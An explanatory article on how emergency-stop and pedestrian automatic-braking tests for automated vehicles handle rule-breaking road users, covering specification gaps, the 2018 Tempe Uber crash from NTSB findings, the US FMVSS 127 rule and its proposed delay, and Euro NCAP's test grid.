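# Emergency-stop and unexpected-behaviour testing of autonomous vehicles, and how specifications cover road users who break the rules

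## What stopping tests check, and what a specification assumes about other people

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of a vehicle's driving, so nobody has to watch the road while the system is in control. Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road and intervening. This difference matters for testing because a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody to make up for something its designers forgot, as an attentive driver can with an assistance system.

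The designers of an ADS work from a specification, a written statement of what the vehicle must do, under which conditions, and on what assumptions about other people. It includes the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is to drive. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) points out that describing the conditions does not establish what the vehicle must be able to do in them, and that safety teams therefore lack a complete target for their tests.

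Many of those tests check whether a vehicle brakes in time when, for example, a dummy pedestrian slides out on a test track or a simulated car cuts in. On public roads, people also cross against signals, run red lights and walk out from behind vans. A vehicle may fail to stop for such a person because something in it went wrong, or because its designers never required it to cope with such a person. Do stopping tests, and tests of unexpected behaviour more generally, find what the designers left out before the public encounters it? And how should a specification deal with people who break traffic rules?

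### From sensor to brake

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a highly automated driving system into components for sensing, understanding, decision and action. Dividing it into five steps instead makes it easier to see what can go wrong when a person behaves unexpectedly.

The first step is detection, in which software picks out objects from the signals returned by cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A child behind a parked van returns no signal, so the software cannot detect her until she steps out.

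Next the software classifies each object as, for example, a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or a road sign. Machine-learning classifiers give probabilities, which can change sharply from one video frame to the next. In an illustration by Burton and colleagues, a classifier gives an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Because a road sign stays where it is, this change of label also changes the forecast of where the object will be a second later.

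That forecast is the prediction step, where the software can directly include the assumption that other road users obey the rules. In the set-based method that *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes, the software computes all the space that another car might occupy, then removes the regions where the car would violate traffic rules. The vehicle plans its path around what remains, so a driver who runs a red light is in a region that the software has removed. A wrong prediction is also particularly risky when the software expects others to yield, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018). The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 ran software that did not allow for people crossing where she crossed.

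The planner then chooses a path and a speed. It can fail even with a correct prediction, for instance by passing a row of parked cars too fast to stop for anyone who emerges. It may also have no acceptable path left. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) gives the example of a driver who cuts in illegally, making it impossible to keep a safe distance at all times. If safe distance were an absolute rule, the planner would have no permitted move. The paper's method instead penalises the breach heavily, so the planner can still find a way out of a situation that already violates the rule.

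Last, the brakes carry out the command, and tyre grip limits how quickly the car can slow down. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, recommends at least doubling the gap on wet roads and leaving up to ten times as much on ice. If the planner uses a dry-road value for grip in the rain, the car will brake too late even if every earlier step worked.

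### Stopping distance

The distance that a vehicle needs in order to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed: twice the speed takes four times the distance.

Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* gives the rule behind the Code's table of typical stopping distances, which is that a car travelling at v miles per hour stops in v + v²/20 feet. This corresponds to a reaction time of about 0.68 seconds and a deceleration of about 6.56 metres per second squared. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car covers 9 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, 23 metres in all. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), it covers 21 and 75 metres, 96 in all. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026)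 traces these values to the Code's 1959 and 1965 editions.

Critics dispute the reaction time more than the braking. The road-safety charity Brake asked the Transport Research Laboratory for evidence, and Brake's *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* reports that the laboratory put drivers' average thinking time at 1.5 seconds. That adds 11 metres to the Highway Code's stopping distance at 30 mph and 25 metres at 70 mph. An ADS also has a reaction time, which starts when the person first becomes visible to a sensor and consists of delays in detection, classification, prediction and planning.

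In a worked example, someone steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. The time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is 1.5 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.68 seconds, the car cannot stop in time and hits the person at about 14 mph. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it stops 2 metres short. If the person steps out only 12 metres ahead, no reaction is quick enough, because braking alone takes nearly 14 metres. A car doing 20 mph with the same 0.3-second reaction time would stop in 9 metres.

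### The specification as a conditional

In its simplest form, the safety requirement on an ADS is that the vehicle avoids collision if it is inside its operational design domain and all other road users stay within a set of behavioural assumptions A. A behavioural assumption is a stated limit on what another road user will do, such as a pedestrian's highest walking speed or a driver's hardest braking.

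Research planners make the condition explicit. The guarantee in *SanDRA* (2025), which combines a language model with a formal safety check, covers any behaviour by other road users that is consistent with the assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions. In *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors*, Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024) model each road user's motion with upper and lower bounds on acceleration. They define a path as "unanticipated" if the model cannot produce it within those bounds, and they count illegal behaviour as unanticipated too.

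At each time step, their planner computes an efficient path that tolerates a small probability of collision. It then checks whether, after the first move along that path, the vehicle would still have a plan that avoids collision for every behaviour inside the bounds. If so, the vehicle makes the move. Otherwise, it follows a cautious plan that avoids collision throughout. Once someone moves outside the bounds, both plans may fail, and the guarantee no longer holds. The planner then minimises the probability of a collision.

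It is easy to forget to specify what a vehicle should do when other people don't behave as assumed, because an if-then statement requires nothing when its "if" is false. Suppose the assumptions exclude people who cross against the signal. A vehicle that drove into every one of them would still satisfy the specification. A usable specification therefore needs an "otherwise" clause for people outside its assumptions, and much of the safety around rule-breakers depends on that clause.

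*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes two extremes for A, the behaviour assumed of other road users. If A includes every possible behaviour, all the nearby drivers in dense traffic could be trying to hit the vehicle, and it would probably have a collision every few seconds whatever it did. If A includes only perfect obedience to the rules, planning is easy, but the guarantee does not cover real traffic. Some designers aim only for "legal safety", which means they verify the vehicle against law-abiding road users and claim that any remaining collision is not its fault. This addresses liability but does little to protect pedestrians.

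Nobody writes such a set of assumptions for human drivers. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that people are generally good at filling in the details of a loosely stated goal, such as driving from York to London. With an autonomous system, the machine has to make those decisions. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend, often without stating it, and the explicit specification they build from. They consider a complete specification of an urban environment impossible.

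### Three kinds of failure

A collision inside the operational design domain can have three quite different explanations.

A specification gap occurs when another person's behaviour lies outside A and the specification requires no useful response, although a vehicle could have coped. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an automated vehicle is driving past parked vehicles on a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The operational design domain includes pedestrians and stationary vehicles, but nobody has specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas which may contain pedestrians. The vehicle keeps to its lane, travelling too fast to stop in time. To fix this, the engineers first add hidden areas to the specification and require the vehicle to respond to people in them. They then label such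 areas in the data used to train the software.

An implementation fault is a failure inside A. The specification covered the pedestrian and required the vehicle to stop, but a flickering classifier, a dirty sensor or a software bug prevented it from stopping. The engineers repair the product and leave the specification unchanged.

The remaining possibility is that nobody could have avoided the crash, as with the person 12 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) excludes from its evaluation collisions that are caused by other people's misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. The exclusion is reasonable, but whether the system could have prevented a crash depends on the moment from which its actions are judged. The crash was unavoidable once the pedestrian appeared, but the car could have been doing 20 mph if it had slowed a few seconds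 earlier. Under Rule 126 of the Highway Code, drivers should keep to a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. The specification has to settle whether the space beside a row of parked vans counts as clear, so a crash that appears unavoidable may be the result of a gap in the specification.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses a regulatory requirement that draws the same distinctions. An automated driving system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An event is reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough, by a stated standard, that the designer should have planned for it, and this test determines what belongs in the specification. To judge whether a collision was preventable, assessors can use a reference driver model, which is a mathematical model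 of an attentive human driver, and check whether such a driver would have avoided it.

One failed stopping test does not distinguish between these explanations, because the dummy ends up on the ground in each case. Nolte and colleagues treat this as an advantage in early safety analysis, where a hazard can be described by the vehicle's behaviour without settling whether electronics, a sensor, a machine-learning component or the specification was at fault. To find the cause, engineers need the text of A, a log of the output and timing of each step from detection to braking, and a stopping-distance calculation. They also need repeat runs, because a classifier that fails on one frame may succeed on the next.

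### Stops that differ in purpose, and people who may override the rules

An emergency stop is hard braking to avoid or soften an imminent collision. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an ADS is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a traffic-jam system that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its lane if the human driver does not take over within a set time after a request.

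A vehicle can do well at emergency stops and badly at reaching a minimal risk condition. Metres and fractions of a second decide whether an emergency stop succeeds. For a minimal risk condition, the stopping place matters more, since a car at rest on a level crossing or in front of a fire station is stable but still a danger. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, notes that the draft does not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, or define an unsafe place.

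Specifications also have to distinguish people who break traffic law from people who may lawfully override its normal rules. The vehicle should avoid hitting a rule-breaker but not copy them. It should comply with an authorised override, which is a lawful instruction that replaces the normal rule. The Highway Code requires drivers to obey both traffic lights (rule 109) and signals from police officers (rule 105), but when an officer waves traffic through a red light, the vehicle should follow the officer's signal. An opinion piece in Streetsblog, a US publication on streets and transport, adds construction workers and ambulances to the list and argues that regulators should include these situations in the safety test.

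A human driver resolves such conflicts on the spot. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on traffic rules in logical form that shares its title with the article by Burton and colleagues, observes that some departures from a rule are legally valid exceptions, and that designers must set an autonomous vehicle's general rules when they build it. They must also give the vehicle a way to tell an officer from a passer-by in a bright jacket, which is again a classification problem.

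### The argument for testing, and two doubts

The case for stopping tests as a way to find omissions runs as follows.

1. A specification requires certain behaviour, on the condition that others stay within A.
2. Nobody can test every situation that the specification covers, so engineers test a sample.
3. Halting tests and edge-case tests take the sample from near the limits: short distances, high speeds, late appearances, odd movements.
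4. When the vehicle fails there, engineers trace the cause. In some cases they find that the vehicle did what the specification required, and that the requirement was missing or wrong.
5. Engineers therefore discover omissions on the track or in simulation, before the public meets them on the road.

One doubt about the third step is that if engineers derive the tests from the specification, the tests share its omissions. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a matrix of tests for each requirement, so a requirement missing from the specification would have no tests. In Nolte's example, a team that had never specified hidden areas would have no reason to put a dummy in one.

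Stopping tests can draw on driving law, which is partly independent of the specification. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) translate driving codes into logical expressions that a computer can monitor while the vehicle drives. Such codes allow for other people's mistakes. Rule 146 of the Highway Code, for example, warns that pedestrians, particularly children, may step out without seeing the driver. But it tells drivers to "try to anticipate" what pedestrians might do without giving a distance or speed, so an engineer who wants a pass mark has to supply both. Tests can also draw on crash records and automated searches for failures. How much a stopping test can reveal depends heavily on whether it draws on something besides the specification.

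The other doubt, about step five, is that passing a finite list of tests shows little about events that are not on it. Suppose engineers drew 300 situations at random from the traffic that a vehicle will meet, and the vehicle passed every one. They could then claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 such situations, which is a weak claim for a vehicle that meets thousands. Even that inference does not apply to a written test list, because it contains the situations its writers thought of, not a random sample. Standards such as UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous products, prompt developers to lengthen the list, but it is still finite.

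The draft UN regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Nolte and colleagues, who hold that developers cannot foresee every situation, also want field monitoring that can ground a fleet in severe cases. But monitoring can reveal an omission only after a vehicle has met the omitted situation in traffic.

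## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian crossing where the software expected none

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system (ADS) that was still under development. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

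The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash largely from data the vehicle recorded. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg started crossing from a wide central reservation, where a brick pattern looked like a footpath but signs prohibited crossing. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet (116 metres) north and 2,700 feet (823 metres) south.

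### The last six seconds

Uber's software labelled each object that it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path. For Herzberg, the NTSB gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
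| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

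Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. For the next four seconds, every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane, so the car did not brake for her. It slowed slightly near the end only because its route turned right at the next junction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

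### From the label to the predicted path

The software predicted paths partly from "goals", which were default destinations for each class of object. For example, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a newly labelled bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk.

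Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, as though a new object had appeared. A few of those positions in a row would have shown something moving sideways across the road, which could have made up for the missing goal. As a result, while Herzberg was walking across the lanes, the software predicted after most label changes that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

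The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Its report gives two different accounts of which step this omission affected. In the factual section, the NTSB says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. In the analysis, it says the software could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block, and it treats her misclassification as an example of how hard classification is for any automated driving system.

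The analysis fits the rest of the evidence better, because the software could predict a mid-block crossing from a person's speed and direction if it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian. The missing goal was a specification gap, the unstable label was closer to an implementation fault, and each made the other worse. The software might have predicted her path without the goal if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, or without a steady label if it had kept her earlier positions.

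### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber limited the ADS to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, although police tests showed that the car could average about 9 on that road. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the second began.

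Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist and the car makes an extreme manoeuvre. Unnecessary hard braking, which may cause a car to be hit from behind, is still a problem for robotaxis.

After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber did not allow it to brake fully just to soften an impact. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule other than Uber's reliance on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

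These rules worked badly together. If avoiding a collision already requires more braking than the limits allow, it will require even more after a second without braking, during which a car at 44 mph travels about 20 metres. Unless the hazard went away by itself, the software would nearly always end up slowing the car gradually, so it responded most weakly in the most urgent situations. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining this with a ban on braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

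Even so, the lost second probably mattered less than the wrong predictions. Based on the reported speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph, because deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared under that jerk limit. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits, so a correct prediction then would have been early enough.

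The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, a form of driver assistance, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was in control. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors in the simulations, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

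### The operator's part

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

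The design depended heavily on her, however, to respond to people the software's assumptions didn't cover. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the ADS in control, and research that the NTSB cites shows that people become worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable. Uber could have foreseen that the operator, its main safeguard, would sometimes look away from the road.

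### Tests that would have exposed the gap

A simple stopping test could have missed the problem, because the software might have labelled an ordinary pedestrian dummy correctly the whole time it crossed the track in front of the car, and predicted its path from its movement. A more revealing test would have used a dummy pushing a bicycle at night, far from any crosswalk, with the car travelling at 45 mph and the operator told not to intervene.

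Engineers could also have found the gap without a test track. If they had listed the goals available to each class of object, they would have found none for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Replaying recorded drives while deliberately changing an object's label would have shown that the predicted path reset each time. Simulating a case where avoiding a collision required slightly more than the permitted braking, and the operator did nothing, would have shown the car hitting someone at close to full speed.

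Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. It trained its operators on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians, a situation its software design left out. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was driving, and Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. Reviewing any takeover for a jaywalker could have shown Uber the omission.

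Crash records would have been less useful, because a test list that Uber compiled from past collisions would have left out the kind of crossing Herzberg was making when she was killed. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, usually from behind. In one, the test vehicle hit a bent bollard, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle in its lane. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary test vehicle. None involved a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian, and the ten-year crash history of that part of Mill Avenue contained no pedestrian injuries either.

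It was also unclear who at Uber should have asked for such tests. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in the field. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have anticipated, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Nobody outside the company checked either, because Arizona required no application from developers who tested with a person in the vehicle.

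### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each part of the software that had failed in Tempe:

- Crossing mid-block became a possible goal for a pedestrian.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even if this would only soften the impact.
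- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while the ADS was driving, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.

Uber also put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This shows that Uber had repaired the known failure, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but this was at 25 mph or less, so it is little evidence of whether the original worry about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

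### Jaywalking as a legal category

Jaywalking means walking in or across a road in a way that breaks traffic rules. In the United States, everyone originally had an equal right to use the road, provided they took care not to injure others. Kansas City banned diagonal crossing in 1911. As cars killed more people, the motor industry campaigned to blame careless pedestrians. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted restrictions drafted by the car lobby, and other American cities copied them. Britain has no such offence and leaves pedestrians to judge when it is safe to cross most roads.

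Since 2023, police in California have been allowed to stop pedestrians for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024, after generations of New Yorkers had crossed against the lights. Copenhagen historically had similar restrictions at signalled crossings, but far fewer people there ignored them. The law is therefore a poor guide to where people will walk, and a behavioural assumption based on it can become legally out of date even if pedestrians' behaviour doesn't change.

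Herzberg broke Arizona law, which required her to use a crosswalk on that stretch and to yield to vehicles if she crossed anywhere else. The NTSB listed her crossing as a contributing factor and thought methamphetamine may have affected her judgement. But Arizona law also required drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on the road, with no exception for those crossing illegally.

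## Track tests of automatic braking for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver-assistance system that Uber had switched off in Tempe, applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Its track tests are the most standardised emergency-stop tests in use. A car drives at a set speed towards a dummy, which a motorised platform usually carries across the car's path. The two best-known sets of tests come from Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), a US regulation, and Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme for new cars.

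### The US rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, adopted FMVSS 127 in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). As National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when about to hit a vehicle and up to 45 mph when about to hit a pedestrian, but it doesn't have to stop in time from those speeds. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* gives the exact pedestrian limit as 45.3 mph.

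Track tests check whether the car stops in time. According to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a company that sells test equipment, an adult or child dummy crosses from the left or right, stands in the car's path, or walks along it. Laboratories run the tests in several lighting conditions, including at night with low and high beams, and the car must not touch the dummy. In two further tests, the car must not brake unnecessarily, once for a steel plate on the road and once while passing between two other vehicles.

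In another test, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. Tests are also written specifications and can be wrong in the same ways, and the original rule contained a mistake in this one. NHTSA corrected it six months later in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), after manufacturers and others petitioned the agency to reconsider the rule.

FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* states that a car must succeed in every run to pass. When NHTSA tried the tests on five vehicles in 2023, the smallest and lightest vehicle passed them all, and the other four each failed at least two. FLIR makes thermal cameras and would like manufacturers to add them to these systems, but the results it cites are NHTSA's.

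### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, nevertheless presents the change as settled.

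The regulator's main reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asks for data on false alarms and on the risks of unexpected braking, the problem that had worried Uber. The formal notice, which Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes, adds a commercial reason. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and may not sell a model they cannot certify as compliant.

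Safety groups object to the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary because the industry had more than five years to comply and about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group finds it "particularly confounding" that the same government department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also condemned the delay. When NHTSA adopted the rule in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, already considered a five-year compliance period too long.

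The main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wants changes to the rule itself. It sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story published by Boursorama, reports that the group considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, objects particularly to the 62 mph requirement for vehicles ahead, and predicts erratic braking. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

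The one car that passed in 2023 is evidence against "practically impossible", at least for the pedestrian tests. It is weaker evidence that every manufacturer could certify every model by 2029. The 90% figure doesn't establish that either, because it includes all cars with AEB, whether or not their AEB would pass.

### Euro NCAP's grid

Euro NCAP does not decide whether a car may be sold, so it can give partial credit. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out these pedestrian tests, in which the near side is the side of the car closer to the kerb:

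| What the dummy does | Dummy's speed (km/h) | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the near side | 5 | 10 to 60 | Day and night |
| Adult runs across from the far side | 8 | 10 to 60 | Day and night |
| Child runs out from behind parked vehicles on the near side | 5 | 10 to 60 | Day and night |
| Adult crosses the road that the car is turning into | 5 | 10 to 25 | Day |
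| Adult walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 5 | 10 to 60 for braking, 50 to 80 for a warning | Day and night |

The laboratory raises the car's speed between tests, usually in steps of 10 km/h. It also varies where the car would hit the dummy without braking. For an adult crossing ahead of the car, this point ranges from 10% to 90% of the way across the car's front. A dummy near the side it entered from has only just moved into the car's path, so the system usually has less warning.

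In the crossing tests, a car earns full marks if it avoids the dummy. If it starts at 60 km/h and hits the dummy, it earns three-quarters of the marks for an impact at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h and a quarter at up to 30 km/h. In the turning tests, a car earns marks only if it avoids contact. A warning counts only if it comes at least 1.7 seconds before the collision.

The child is described as running but moves at 5 km/h, an adult's walking pace and also a limit in some approval rules for automated driving. A real child coming out from between parked cars could easily run faster, leaving the car less time to respond.

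### What the tests show about an ADS

None of the crossing tests includes a crosswalk or a traffic light, so the dummy simulates a pedestrian crossing mid-block. The tests therefore cover the kind of pedestrian that Uber's design omitted, and they require a car to brake whether or not the crossing is legal.

The dummy in these tests has an ordinary shape and moves in a straight line at a constant speed, so an ADS that failed one would give its developers good reason to keep it off the road. A pass is evidence that the steps from detection to braking work together at the tested speeds, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would drive in traffic, where people hesitate, turn back or cross in groups.

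The tests also leave out the important decision of how fast to approach. The car is held at a fixed speed until one of its systems intervenes, because the result would otherwise depend on the driver. An ADS chooses its own speed, and slowing down beside a row of parked vans would usually be safer than braking well from 60 km/h. A test with a fixed approach speed cannot show whether an ADS would slow down there.

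Some of the tests depend on having a driver. In the warning test at 80 km/h, the car approaches a pedestrian walking ahead of it at 5 km/h. A warning 1.7 seconds before the collision comes when they are about 35 metres apart. Euro NCAP assumes a reaction time of 1.2 seconds in its warning tests with other vehicles. A driver who took that long here would have about 10 metres left, too little to brake to a walking pace, and would have to steer around the pedestrian. An ADS has no driver to warn, so the warning test does not apply to it. Euro NCAP tests automatic braking for pedestrians only up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

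Herzberg's crossing would have fallen outside this grid both because Uber's car was travelling at about 44 mph and because she was pushing a bicycle. Euro NCAP's dummies represent only an adult on foot, a child on foot and an adult riding a bicycle.

### Tuning to the test

If manufacturers know the exact speeds, dummies and movements in advance, they can adjust a system until it passes and learn little about how it performs in other situations. Euro NCAP now makes adjusting systems to the test harder in two ways.

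The manufacturer predicts a result for each combination of speed and point of impact, and the laboratory checks a random sample. The three scenarios in which someone crosses ahead of the car contain 156 combinations, counting day and night separately. The laboratory normally checks 30 of them, leaving out any for which the manufacturer predicts a score of zero. The manufacturer does not have to supply evidence for its predictions. However, in the standard range of tests, where the laboratory checks three combinations per scenario, the manufacturer loses a third of the scenario's marks if one check fails and all of them if two fail.

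The other is what Euro NCAP calls "robustness layers", which are small changes to the standard test. In the scenarios where someone crosses ahead of the car, the laboratory may:

- make the dummy 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower;
- start the dummy a quarter closer to the point of impact;
- turn the dummy's path by up to 20 degrees;
- let a human driver hold the speed and steering instead of a robot.

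It picks one change at random for each scenario, from those that the manufacturer says its car can handle. These changes would expose a system that worked only when the pedestrian moved at exactly 5 km/h or crossed at right angles to the road. But the changes are modest, since the fastest pedestrian moves at 11 km/h, a jogging pace, and nobody stops halfway or turns back. They are also published, so a manufacturer can simulate them all beforehand.

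A car also loses few points for failing the robustness layers. If it fails a test with a change in place, it repeats the test without the change and can still earn all the standard points. The robustness layers account for only 1 of the 10 points available for pedestrian tests, compared with 8 for the standard grid.

Changes in what the sensors detect matter at least as much, and Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer to assess them. For rain, fog, low sun and dummies of a different colour or shape, the manufacturer submits data from real driving, and the laboratory runs no check. Euro NCAP may ask for track tests of some other conditions, such as glare from another car's headlamps or a different arrangement of parked vehicles.

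The new protocol therefore partly answers the criticism by making it difficult to tune a system to a few known runs, but a manufacturer can still tune to the published grid and the variations around it. Some of this is unavoidable, because laboratories need repeatable tests to compare cars fairly. NHTSA, which is planning a separate rule on assessing ADSs, also expects to use repeatable tests.

### Reflective clothing, children and people missing from the grid

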